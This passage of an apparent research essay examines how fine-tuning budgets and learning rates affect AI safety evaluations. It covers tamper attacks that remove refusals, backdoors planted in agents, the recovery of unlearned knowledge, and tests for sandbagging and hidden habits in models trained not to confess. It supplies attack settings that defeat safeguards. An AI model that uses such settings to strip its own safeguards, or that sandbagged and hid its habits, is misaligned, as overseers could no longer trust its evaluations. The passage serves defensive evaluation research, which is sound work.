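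| Step | Learning rate at this step, as a share of the peak | Summed learning rate so far | Sum for a complete run of this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 31% | 0.0016 | 0.0052 |
| 331 | 98% | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| 1,057 | 87% | 0.086 | 0.053 |
| 3,375 | 0% | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The checkpoint at step 104 has less than a third of the reach of a run planned for 104 steps, so an attacker with 104 steps might succeed even if this checkpoint still refuses harmful requests. Zloczower and colleagues also warn that their early checkpoints do not show the minimum training an attacker would need.

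At step 1,057, the problem is instead that the learning rate is still close to its peak, so the weights are still changing in large steps when the researcher copies them. The checkpoint has a larger sum of learning rates than a complete run of the same length, but the complete run would have spent its last few hundred steps making progressively smaller changes. Whether those smaller changes help depends on the rate. In O'Neill and colleagues' runs, a constant learning rate beat a cosine schedule only when the rate was too low. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run resembles the end of a constant-rate run, so at a high rate it may understate what a finished run of the same length could do.

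Saved checkpoints are still worth testing, but the score at step 500 of a long run could be higher or lower than the score from a 500-step run, so it can't be used as a substitute.

### Searching over the settings

Zloczower and colleagues varied little besides the length of the attack and the learning rate. Hossain and colleagues instead used a search program to choose the settings for each model separately. Their benchmark, TamperBench, covers nine attacks and 21 open models, most of them with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. Its main measure is again StrongREJECT, so the results are about willingness.

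For each fine-tuning attack on each model, the program tried 40 configurations, using the results of earlier trials to choose later ones. It could set the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.001, train for 16 to 1,024 steps, and vary the schedule, the prompt format and, for LoRA, the rank. At a constant rate, the learning rate summed over all steps could vary by a factor of 64,000. From the 40 results, the researchers kept the most harmful model whose score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, had fallen by no more than a tenth.

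At least one attack raised the harmfulness score of each of the 21 models above 0.74. Five of the models were published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with built-in defences. The defences mostly failed, although TAR lowered the harmfulness score after the worst attack by 0.12. TAR also damaged the model before any attack, leaving it with an MMLU-Pro score of about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of the drop occurred because the model didn't answer in the requested format, but a more lenient judge raised the score only to 24%.

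The limit on lost capability greatly changed what the search found. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. An attacker would have little use for that model, and an evaluator would learn little from seeing it fail a hard biology test.

Hossain and colleagues' main results include only the best of 40 trials, so they don't show what a single default setting would have found. Their scores often passed 0.8, while Zloczower and colleagues' stayed near 0.53, but the two sets shouldn't be compared because the teams used different test requests and judges. When Hossain and colleagues rescored their own results with a small fine-tuned judge like the one Zloczower and colleagues used, the average for malicious attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 0.85 to 0.76. At least part of the gap is therefore unrelated to the training budget.

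They tested a limited budget more directly when they tuned the defences too. Several defences were designed to resist weaker attackers, so they defined a weakened attack of at most 64 steps, with only 2% harmful data.

1. They searched for the strongest version of the weakened attack on the undefended model.
2. They searched for the defence settings that best resisted that version.
3. They attacked the tuned model again, with fresh searches over both the weakened attack and the full-strength one.

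Tuning the defences helped against the weakened, 64-step attack. Harmfulness after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07 for Booster on Qwen3-8B, and from 0.39 to 0.22 for a version of TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, neither defence kept the score below 0.82 on any model, with or without tuning. A developer who had run only the 64-step attack on the tuned Qwen3-8B would therefore have reported a nearly perfect safeguard. The full-strength attack used more harmful data as well as more steps, so the step limit may not explain the whole difference.

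This is a good reason to distrust any result from a budget that the developer knew in advance. Finke and colleagues make the same point about elicitation protocols. Here, a developer can make the result unreliable without intending to, just by choosing the settings that pass a fixed test.

Hossain and colleagues also checked whether a wider search would have found stronger attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a search of 70 trials with 64 harmful examples reached a score of about 0.63. Adding two other optimisers to the search did not improve on this, but using 3,000 examples raised the best score to around 0.7. So once the learning rate and step count are well chosen, adding data may help more than further tuning. Hossain and colleagues also cite a 2025 review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which found a much larger discrepancy across the field. Developers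 of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of safeguards, the best last only several hundred steps.

TamperBench tests models that contain harmful knowledge but refuse to provide it. It does not test safeguards that keep such knowledge out of a model, such as the training-data filtering that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues test in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Its step counts therefore don't measure how many steps an attacker would need to teach a model something it never learned.

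### What the learning rate does by itself

In a search over many settings, it is hard to tell how much the learning rate contributes. A cleaner comparison comes from research on how harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored the risk of each example in an ordinary instruction dataset by how much one training step on it pushes the weights towards those of a harmful model and away from those of a safe one. They then fine-tuned models on groups of 1,000 examples, from the riskiest to the safest, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

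After training on the riskiest group of examples, Qwen3-8B complied with 71% of the requests at a learning rate of 0.00005 and 13.9% at 0.00001. The two figures come from different experiments in the paper, but both experiments used the same model, dataset and method of choosing the riskiest examples. A developer who checked this data only at the lower rate would have thought it fairly safe to train on, but someone else training on it at the higher rate would have ended up with a model that complies most of the time.

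Again, this measures willingness. But the training examples contained no harmful answers, so any harmful content the model produced must have drawn on what it had learned earlier.

Wang and colleagues also looked at what happens between the start and the end of a run. They defined a danger direction $V$ as the difference between the weights of a model trained on harmful answers and the original weights $\theta_0$. At each step $t$ of harmless training they measured how far the weights had moved along it:

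$$p(t) = \left\langle \theta_t - \theta_0,\; \frac{V}{\lVert V \rVert} \right\rangle.$$

$p$ is more informative than the summed learning rate because it doesn't count movement in unrelated directions. In a run on 5,000 examples with Qwen3-8B, $p$ rose quickly from 0 to about 6, while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The weights then drifted more slowly, but the safety score fell to below 1.

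An evaluator who stopped at the end of the first phase would have seen a mild effect that seemed to be levelling off, since the weights were changing more slowly. A straight line through the early points would have badly underestimated the fall that followed. A fixed budget works worst on a curve like this, but not every run produced one. The same model behaved this way on two datasets, as did Llama-2, but Llama-3.1 lost its safety more evenly on one of them. All these runs used a low learning rate of 0.000005, which the researchers chose to keep the path smooth.

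The final safety score fell from 3.8 to −0.3 as the dataset grew from 3,000 to 50,000 examples. Every run lasted ten epochs with a batch size of eight, so training grew from about 3,750 steps to 62,500. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more training. The experiments on locked models have a similar problem, because the number of epochs changes with the number of demonstrations.

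Using one learning rate for every model can also distort a comparison between them. Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 at a learning rate of 0.00005, on examples they had ranked by risk using the smallest model. After training on the thousand riskiest examples, the 8-billion-weight model complied with 71% of harmful requests, the 14-billion model with 55% and the 32-billion model with 29%. The larger models may be more robust, the ranking may suit them less well, or the learning rate may be too low for them. Hossain and colleagues, who tuned the settings for each model and trained on harmful data, found the 32-billion model about as easy to alter as the 8-billion one (0.86 and 0.81). But O'Neill and colleagues found that the best LoRA learning rate was the same for models from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, which is evidence against the rate being too low for the larger models.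 A learning-rate sweep on each model is needed to settle the question.

Full fine-tuning raises the same difficulty. When Wang and colleagues used it, they lowered the learning rate to 0.000005, and Qwen3-8B complied with only 10.7% of requests after training on the thousand riskiest examples. Full fine-tuning may weaken refusals less than LoRA does, or the learning rate may have been too low to have much effect.

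### Too little movement or too much damage

Fine-tuning can fail to bring out an ability because the learning rate is too low or too high. Suppose a model has a single weight, and its training loss is a parabola with its lowest point at the weight that brings out the ability. Each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance to that point by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ measures how steeply the parabola curves. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.0001, 500 steps cover only 5% of the distance, and the ability stays hidden. If $\eta\lambda$ is 2.5, every step overshoots the lowest point and lands 1.5 times as far away on the other side.

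More steps solve the problem when the learning rate is too low. At the low rate here, 30,000 steps would cover 95% of the distance. If the rate is too high, more steps make the problem worse. An evaluator therefore can't always compensate for a poor learning rate with a longer run, and two runs with equal summed learning rates can end very differently. Real models have billions of weights, and the loss is much more sharply curved in some directions than in others. The same rate may barely move the model in the direction that matters while it damages something the model needs for every task.

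In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of failure when they trained hidden behaviours into Qwen3-8B. The model acted as an agent that used software tools to carry out tasks, and each backdoor made it take a malicious action when a trigger, such as a certain location, appeared in its input. The researchers measured how often the trigger worked and how often the agent completed harmless tasks. These rates measure a newly installed behaviour and general usefulness, not willingness or latent knowledge. But the learning rate plays the same role whether training installs a behaviour or uncovers one.

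In a LoRA sweep over seven backdoors, a learning rate of 0.000003 was too low for two of them, which never fired. The range that worked also varied between backdoors. One worked perfectly at every rate from 0.00003 to 0.001, but another needed at least 0.0001. Someone who chose 0.00003 because it worked for the first would have wrongly concluded that the second could not be trained in.

Six LoRA configurations with high learning rates produced models whose backdoors fired every time but which completed only 0 to 8% of their harmless tasks. The original model completed 50 to 69%, depending on the type of task. Full fine-tuning was less prone to this problem, but at certain learning rates it also produced models that completed only 0 to 4%. Measurements of the backdoor did not show this loss of ability, so a team that relied on one default learning rate could end up with one of these models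 without knowing it.

In one experiment, Huang and colleagues trained several backdoors into the same model, removed one by further training, and checked whether the others had gone too. Of the 60 others, 52 had gone. They used the same learning rate and schedule throughout, and note that they did not search over either. The remaining eight backdoors may be unusually durable, or removing them may have required a different learning rate.

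The damaged agents are especially worrying for capability elicitation because they had learned exactly what they were trained on. Taylor and colleagues' blue team, for example, chose the learning rate based on the model's accuracy on its training question. A model as damaged as Huang and colleagues' worst agents would pass that check easily, then fail the dangerous tasks because it could no longer do much at all.

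## When does more training teach a capability instead of revealing it?

Too high a learning rate can make a capable model look incapable. A long run on good data can cause the opposite error, because it may teach the model something new. If an evaluator fine-tunes a model on 10,000 worked chemistry problems and it then solves new ones, the result shows that the model can learn chemistry, but not that it was hiding that ability before the training. Taylor and colleagues' blue team saw this problem on a small scale when harmless models got better at tic-tac-toe after copying one demonstrated game.

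Mistaking a taught capability for a latent one does limited damage when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because attackers can repeat the training. It still helps to know where the ability came from. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that drawing out a latent ability may take so little data and computing that people with few resources can do it, while teaching a new one takes more. An attacker who has to supply the knowledge could also supply it to another open model, so publishing this one adds less danger.

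A developer who suspects sandbagging and mistakes a newly taught ability for a hidden one will wrongly conclude that the original model was underperforming. The same mistake can affect tests of whether training has removed some knowledge. If the evaluator's data teaches the model that knowledge again, the model will fail the test even if the removal was perfect.

One check is to give the same training to a similar model that lacks the ability. Write $s_M(B)$ for the score of the suspect model after training with budget $B$, and $s_0(B)$ for the score of the comparison model. The useful quantity is the difference:

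$$D(B) = s_M(B) - s_0(B).$$

$D$ is near zero when the budget is so small that both models fail, and also when it is so large that both learn the task. Suppose the two models score 12% and 11% after 50 steps, 60% and 15% after 500, and 85% and 82% after 20,000. The 500-step run exposes the hidden ability, although the 20,000-step run gives the highest score. So an evaluator who suspects sandbagging needs a medium budget, while one who wants to know what an attacker could achieve needs the largest budget an attacker might have.

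### Models that never read the dangerous text

A good comparison model differs from the model being tested only in the capability in question, but such pairs are rare. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) created some by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtering out text related to biological threats.

1. A language model drew up a blocklist of key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology.
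2. A program searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the main training documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in.
3. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read the rest and threw out those it judged dangerous.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more blocked terms. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the filtered ones did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. The researchers also suppressed the unfiltered model's biology knowledge by circuit-breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on chosen topics. This let them compare models whose training data contained hardly any of these facts with models that had learned the facts but no longer showed them.

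O'Brien and colleagues then attacked both kinds of model by fine-tuning them on the hazardous documents. Each run made two passes through the documents, totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps at a batch size of 16. The filtered models resisted the attack for the whole run. They estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much training as safeguards that developers add to a finished model.

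A second attack distinguishes revealing from teaching more clearly. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles with no particular connection to biology. The circuit-broken models quickly recovered their biology scores, while the filtered models didn't improve. WikiText could hardly have taught the circuit-broken models the answers, so they must have had them already.

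O'Brien and colleagues compared their 10,000-step attack with the attacks in ten earlier studies and report that theirs used more distinct examples, more steps, and a larger product of steps and batch size than any of them. Lee and colleagues, who also trained models on filtered data, stopped their attacks at 500 steps.

But O'Brien and colleagues still used a fixed and small budget. They report that fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, which would cost less than 70 dollars at two dollars per processor-hour. Wallace and colleagues, by contrast, imagined an attacker with millions of dollars. The fine-tuning text was about 1/1,800 the size of the pretraining text. O'Brien and colleagues also report a single learning rate, 0.00002, for both full-weight and LoRA training. O'Neill and colleagues' best LoRA rate was fifty times higher, although they used different models and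 data. The published curves also average four runs, whereas an attacker would keep the best one. The experiment shows that this much text at this learning rate doesn't teach the filtered models what was removed from their pretraining data, but it doesn't show how much more text would.

O'Brien and colleagues also found score gains that reflected neither hidden nor new knowledge. Their biology test is multiple-choice, and someone who always picks the longest option scores 46%. To address this, they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and built another version that never shows the options together. An attack on the activations raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but not their scores on the other version. In a separate experiment, training on documents full of deliberately wrong biology often raised the scores of filtered models.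 Since these documents couldn't have taught the models the right answers, the researchers suspect that the models had learned tricks for this kind of test. An evaluator who saw only the multiple-choice score might have mistaken either gain for a latent capability.

### Testing on facts that the training left out

Few evaluators can afford to pretrain a comparison model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) proposed a test that does not require one. The unlearning methods they tried it on are now dated, but the test does not depend on them.

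Under a strict definition, an unlearning method has removed a fact only if the resulting weights would be the same, apart from chance, if the fact had been different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has forgotten this, an observer couldn't tell from its weights whether the year was 1948 or 1949. To check, an evaluator needs a set of facts where knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the others. The evaluator trains the model on some of these facts and tests it on the rest.

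Suppose a model knows the opening years of 200 imaginary bakeries. Pellworth Bakery opened in 1931, Tansy Lane Bakery in 1958, and no pattern connects the names to the years. A developer trains the model to forget all 200. An evaluator then fine-tunes it on the correct years for 160 bakeries and asks about the other 40, with four options per question. The results might look like this:

| Model | Correct out of 40, before training | After training on the other 160 |
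|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 36 | 36 |
| Unlearned | 11 | 32 |
| Comparison model that never read about the bakeries | 10 | 11 |

Guessing would give 10 correct answers on the 40 test facts. After training on 160 other facts, the unlearned model gets 32 right. The training facts didn't contain the missing years, so the years were still in the model's weights. If the evaluator had trained on the 40 test facts instead, the comparison model would have memorised them too, and all three models might have scored 40.

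Deeb and Roger summarise such a result by dividing the unlearned model's score by the original's after both have had the same training, which here gives 32/36, or 89%. This ratio slightly overstates recovery, because a model that knew nothing would still get 10/36, or 28%, by guessing. A model that knows $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest gets about $k + (40-k)/4$ right. By this formula, the unlearned model knows about 29 of the years and the original about 35, so about 85% of the knowledge came back.

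This test lets an evaluator raise the learning rate and the number of steps without worrying that the run will teach the answers. Deeb and Roger trained each unlearned version of Llama 3 8B on 628 facts at six learning rates, the highest 32 times the lowest. They checked the score on 157 other facts after each of six epochs and kept the best score. On facts from pretraining, such as the years of twentieth-century events, the ratio was at least 88% for every unlearning method they tried.

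To check the design, the researchers trained a model on random birthdays it had never seen. Its best score on the birthdays left out of training was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Picking the highest of many noisy scores would alone produce some of that difference.

The result was different when Deeb and Roger first taught the model the birthdays through extra fine-tuning and then applied unlearning. The ratio stayed below 35% for two of three unlearning methods. That is not far above what guessing would give, so those methods had either removed the birthdays or hidden them too well for this training to recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is shallower and easier to erase. If so, models that were given an ability by fine-tuning may be poor test cases for how models hold abilities learned in pretraining.

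They also tried to defeat their own test by building a model that hid some birthdays while still answering questions about others of the same kind, so that it couldn't suppress the whole topic. Its score on the hidden birthdays had fallen to 35%, and training on a different part of the set brought it back to 83%.

Most dangerous capabilities don't meet the requirement for independent facts. Practising on a hundred software vulnerabilities makes a person or a model better at finding the next one. Deeb and Roger likewise see no easy way to divide programming ability into independent parts.

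For a skill, an evaluator can instead withhold the correct answers. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares models fine-tuned on correct labels with models fine-tuned on labels they had produced themselves. With about 2,000 examples, the best version of the self-labelling method achieved 91 to 99% of the improvement that correct labels gave, so the correct labels can't have taught the models much they didn't already know. With about 30,000, correct labels had a larger advantage. The extra gain may come from teaching, although more labels could also make elicitation more thorough. This comparison doesn't work on a model that underperforms on purpose, because its own labels will be bad.

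### How much a hundred weights can store

An evaluator can also restrict training so tightly that it can't teach the model a new capability. A short run does this to some extent by keeping the weights near their starting values. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that restricted training to a small number of randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Across several model families and sizes, the share recovered followed an S-shaped curve as the number of trained weights grew.

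The proposed explanation is that each weight gives access to task knowledge the model already has. A hundred weights at 16 bits each store only 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, enough for about two sentences of plain text, so they can't hold much new knowledge. The random choice of weights matters because selecting the 100 most useful out of 7 billion would itself add up to about 2,750 bits of information about the task.

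The argument is convincing for a large body of facts, since a virology textbook can't fit into 200 bytes. It is weaker for a test score, because part of the gap may have little to do with knowledge. A pretrained model often rambles when the test requires a single letter, and a hundred weights can easily encode the instruction to answer with one letter. Donoway and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the one behind the random-weights experiments, warn that models learn a task's format quickly and early, and they recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

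The higher recoveries also come from training more weights, which loosens the storage limit. Ten thousand weights at 16 bits hold 20,000 bytes, about seven pages of text, which is enough for a new procedure. Trained weights rarely store close to 16 bits of useful information each. In Donoway and colleagues' experiments, LoRA began to fall behind full fine-tuning somewhere above one bit per trainable weight when the task was new to the model, and at 0.01 to 0.1 bits when it was not. But even one bit per weight would leave room for 1,250 bytes, a few paragraphs of instructions. Recovering 50% with a hundred weights is therefore better evidence of a latent ability than recovering 95% with ten thousand.

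### How fast the model learns

Learning speed offers evidence without such a tight restriction. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned models to lose the ability to write stories with a plot twist, then trained them to write twists again. The models needed far fewer examples than a comparison model and ended with a lower error. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had put only a thin "wrapper" around the ability.

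Donoway and colleagues turn learning speed into a number of bits. They define the excess description length, or EDL, of a training run on $n$ examples as

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's error on example $i$ just before it first trains on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the trained model's average error on new examples. Both are in bits, so a blind guess among four options has an error of 2 bits. EDL is the area between the learning curve, which plots error against the number of examples, and the curve's final level.

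Two models might both start with an error of 2 bits per question and end at 0.2 bits after training on 1,000 questions. One has a latent ability, and its error drops to 0.2 bits after three questions, so its EDL is $3 \times 1.8$, or 5.4 bits. The other has to learn the subject, and its error falls in a straight line over the whole run. Its error averages 0.9 bits above the final level, so its EDL is about 900 bits. The EDLs differ because the first model's error falls much sooner, even though both models have the same scores before and after training.

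Donoway and colleagues tested models of 1 to 14 billion weights and report that EDL per token fell steadily with more data when the ability was latent, but rose at first when it was new. *Bits That Count* reports a similar contrast for reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning, and finds that eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to reach similar performance.

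EDL depends on the fine-tuning budget, though. If the evaluator cut the learning rate until the model with the latent ability needed 300 questions, its EDL would be 540 bits, and it would look much more like a model learning from scratch. If the rate was so low that the error never changed, EDL would be zero, as expected for training on random labels. So a low EDL is little evidence that training revealed a latent ability unless the score went up, and two EDL values are comparable only if the training settings match.

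Kane and colleagues also rely on learning speed, but they compare it directly with controls instead of converting it into bits. The storage argument doesn't apply to their method, because 5% of an 8-billion-weight model is 400 million weights, which leaves far too much room to teach the habit. One control is another model of similar size that doesn't seem to have the habit. The other is a different habit, which they train into the same model to see whether the model learns it as quickly. They score the models every few steps as well as at the end.

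Kane and colleagues tried the method on seven models from AuditBench, a collection that other researchers had built from Qwen3-14B by giving each copy a hidden habit and training it not to confess. They trained each model on related behaviour rather than the habit itself. For a model with a hidden scepticism about AI legislation, for instance, they used answers that dismissed safety checks and argued for rapid deployment. With 10 to 20% of the LoRA weights in use, all seven models were clearly distinguishable from the original Qwen3-14B. These were relatively easy cases, because the researchers had selected models that already showed their habits clearly.

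Another experiment tested a habit that nobody had planted. Gemma3-27b-it, an open model from Google, tends to express apparent distress after several turns of a frustrating conversation. It learned to express distress openly with 5% of the LoRA weights, but needed at least 25% to learn to answer in Greek or mention birds in nearly every sentence.

Comparisons between habits are hard to interpret because some habits are harder to learn than others. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, has probably been trained against recommending hard drugs, so it could have been slow to learn to recommend them because of that training, not because it lacked the habit. One of Kane and colleagues' test models had a planted habit of leaving tasks unfinished, yet it struggled to learn that habit when they trained 5% of its weights. They don't yet know how often the method raises false alarms or misses a habit.

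These are also tests of what a model tends to do. Redwood Research separates skills from tendencies in its essay but acknowledges that the distinction is hard to define precisely. A model that already knows how to lie about running code may pick up the habit quickly, but a hidden skill at chemistry might not show the same lead over a control.

### Controls, and cases where none can decide

Each of these controls fails on a different kind of model:

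| Control | Evidence of a latent ability | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same training on a model that lacks the ability | Only the suspect improves | Abilities that a large budget teaches to both |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | The ability returns | Locks that open only for relevant examples |
| Held-out facts | Facts outside the training data return | Facts hidden separately, in different parts of the model |
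| The model's own labels | They work as well as correct labels | Deliberate underperformance |
| Very few trainable weights | Much of the gain remains | Abilities that take a larger change to uncover |
| Learning speed | The suspect learns sooner than controls | Abilities behind safeguards that slow down fine-tuning |

Greenblatt and colleagues' toy models are an example of the last row. Models locked from the start of training had the ability just as much as models locked later, but it took longer to appear.

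In some cases the controls may disagree because the question has no definite answer. Donoway and colleagues describe a task that requires several pieces of knowledge, where each training example supplies one of them at random. Say there are ten pieces. A model that lacks $r$ of them needs on average

$$10\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

examples to collect the rest. That comes to 10 examples if one piece is missing, 15 for two, 23 for five and 29 for all ten. Most people would say that the first model nearly had the ability and that the last one had to learn it, but nothing in the sequence marks the point where revealing ends and teaching begins. If every test problem needs all ten pieces, the score will also stay at zero until the final one arrives and then jump. An evaluator who sees a sudden rise can't assume that the training has broken a lock.

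Donoway and colleagues found the same gradation when they changed a model's prior training. After they trained it to multiply using ordinary operator notation, a task that had looked like teaching looked like elicitation instead, and required 10 to 100 times less information. An evaluator who tested the model only after that training would have called the ability latent.

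## Is a fixed budget a form of regularisation?

Some of the controls that separate revealed abilities from taught ones depend on keeping the training small. Machine-learning researchers have also long kept training small because a model that trains too long on a limited set of examples starts to fit their errors and quirks, such as wrong labels, and gets worse on new examples. Techniques that counter this are called regularisation, and they include early stopping and L2 regularisation. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) describes a common belief that these two have much the same effect, because training for only a few steps leaves the weights close to where they began.

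The mathematics behind this belief is sound, but it is not enough to justify a small fine-tuning budget. An evaluator could argue from the belief that 500 steps at a low learning rate keep the model close to the one under test, and that a longer run would add mostly noise. If that were right, a negative result from a small budget would deserve more trust than the number of steps suggests.

### A short run and a penalty on the same loss

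Return to the model with a single weight and a parabola for its training loss. Write $w$ for how far fine-tuning has moved the weight, $w^*$ for the position of the lowest point, $h$ for the curvature and $r$ for the learning rate. The loss is $\tfrac12 h(w-w^*)^2$. Since each step multiplies the remaining distance by $1-rh$, a run of $T$ steps covers this fraction of the way:

$$1-(1-rh)^T.$$

Now suppose that nothing limits the number of steps, but the loss includes a penalty $\tfrac12 a w^2$ for moving away from the start. The weight settles where the two slopes cancel, at $h(w-w^*) + aw = 0$. Solving for $w$ shows that it covers the fraction

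$$\frac{h}{h+a}.$$

When the curvature is low, the first fraction is close to $rTh$ and the second is close to $h/a$. The two agree if

$$a = \frac{1}{rT}.$$

For a model with many weights, the same calculation applies along each direction in which the loss curves independently (the eigenvectors of the loss's matrix of second derivatives). Belharbi (2018), in *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning*, gives the full derivation for a network whose weights start at zero. The algebra is the same for fine-tuning, which starts from the pretrained weights, if $w$ measures the distance from those weights.

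If the learning rate changes during the run, the power $(1-rh)^T$ becomes a product with one factor per step. For small steps, this product depends only on $h$ and the sum of the learning rates, which replaces $rT$. Extra steps can therefore add very little training. If the rate at step $k$ is $0.001/k^2$, the sum never exceeds 0.00165, so a million steps train the model barely further than a hundred.

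Sources give different formulas for the matching penalty because they define the penalty differently. Belharbi and Sonthalia and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front of it, as here. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) omits the ½ but still uses $1/(rT)$, which makes the penalty twice as strong. Some losses are averaged over the training examples and others are summed. With 1,000 examples, summing makes every curvature 1,000 times as large as averaging does.

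The reference point matters even more, and the analogy concerns a penalty centred on the pretrained weights. Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay*, a chapter of an online textbook, shows that under plain gradient descent an L2 penalty centred on zero shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a penalty coefficient of $a=2$ and a learning rate of 0.001, any weight that received no gradient from the training data would shrink by 63% over 500 steps, which would wreck a pretrained model.

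With $r=0.001$, a run of 500 steps matches a penalty of 2, and a run of 50,000 steps matches one of 0.02. The table gives the share of the way to the optimum that each covers:

| Curvature $h$ | 500 steps | Penalty of 2 | 50,000 steps | Penalty of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.3% | 83.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 39.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 98.0% |
| 0.1 | 4.9% | 4.8% | 99.3% | 83.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 39.3% | 33.3% |

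A capability that appears only once the weights have moved most of the way along a direction with a curvature of 0.1 will show up in the 50,000-step run but not in the 500-step run.

A direction is flat when the training examples provide little information about it. In linear regression, the curvature along a direction measures how much the inputs vary in that direction. If one demonstration in a hundred uses a skill, the average loss curves about a hundredth as much in that skill's direction as it would if they all used it. So the abilities a short run misses tend to be those that few demonstrations use.

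If no demonstration exercises the skill, the curvature is zero, so the fraction covered is also zero, however long the run. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call the set of zero-curvature directions a frozen subspace and show that linear networks with more weights than examples always have one. The auditors' failure with Oak looks similar, since about 1,000 steps on harmful requests did not improve its hacking score. However, Oak has 70 billion weights and is far from linear, so it may have failed to improve for other reasons.

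### How close the match is

For small steps, the run always covers at least as much of the way as the matching penalty allows, and never more than about 1.3 times as much. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, turned this closeness into a guarantee about errors. They compared ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty, with gradient descent in infinitely small steps. If the training time equals one divided by the penalty strength, the expected squared error of early stopping is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression. The bound holds at every stopping time and for any inputs. (It is the square of 1.3, because the errors are squared.)

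A factor of 1.69 is small for a statistician choosing between two methods, but for an evaluator, the distance left can matter more than the distance covered. At a curvature of 10, the short run leaves 0.7% of the distance uncovered, while the penalty leaves 16.7%. If an ability needed the last tenth of the distance, only the short run would reveal it.

No single penalty strength reproduces the run exactly. Setting the two fractions equal for each curvature separately shows that the 500 steps act like a penalty of 1.95 where $h$ is 0.1, but only 0.07 where $h$ is 10. Sonthalia and colleagues prove more generally that, under any learning-rate schedule, stopping early gives the solution of a *generalised* ridge problem, in which the penalty can differ between directions. To reproduce ordinary ridge regression, they need a separate learning rate for each curvature. *Regularization-wise double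 descent* (2022) also concludes that L2 regularisation and early stopping generally have different effects when all weights share one strength and one step size.

The link extends beyond linear regression. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) establishes a version for smooth convex losses, which have no separate valleys. *On the connections between algorithmic regularization and penalization for convex losses* (2019) gives an almost necessary and sufficient condition for a training path to coincide with the solutions of some penalised problem. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2024) has the closest of these results to fine-tuning. It proves an equivalence for a series of linear regression tasks, each starting from the weights learned on the previous one, but its gradient steps use a matrix as the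 learning rate, where ordinary training uses a single number. None of these theorems covers a loss with plateaus or several valleys, and a language model's loss can have both.

### Average accuracy or the highest reachable score

Early stopping helps an ordinary developer because flat directions are where training does the most harm. In Advani and Saxe's linear model, let $s^2$ be the typical squared size of the change that the weights need in some direction, and $\sigma^2$ the amount of noise in the training answers. After training for a time $t$, the expected squared error in that direction is

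$$s^2 e^{-2ht} + \frac{\sigma^2}{h}\left(1-e^{-ht}\right)^2.$$

The first term is the part of the needed change that the model has not yet learned, and it shrinks as training continues. The second is the noise that the model has fitted, and it grows towards $\sigma^2/h$, a limit that is largest in directions with low curvature. The model also learns these directions most slowly, so stopping early leaves out most of their noise.

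Stopping early also leaves out most of their signal, and whether it reduces the error overall depends on the noise. Take $h=0.1$ and $s^2=1$. If $\sigma^2=1$, the error in this direction rises from 1 before training to 10 after a very long run, so a developer should stop early. If $\sigma^2=0.01$, the error falls from 1 to 0.1, and stopping early loses most of that improvement. Advani and Saxe find that the best stopping time grows roughly as the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. The theory that seemed to justify a short run therefore also gives an evaluator with correct, carefully checked demonstrations a reason to train for longer.

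With poor demonstrations the ordinary logic returns, although Greenblatt and colleagues gained little from stopping early when they trained on a weak model's answers.

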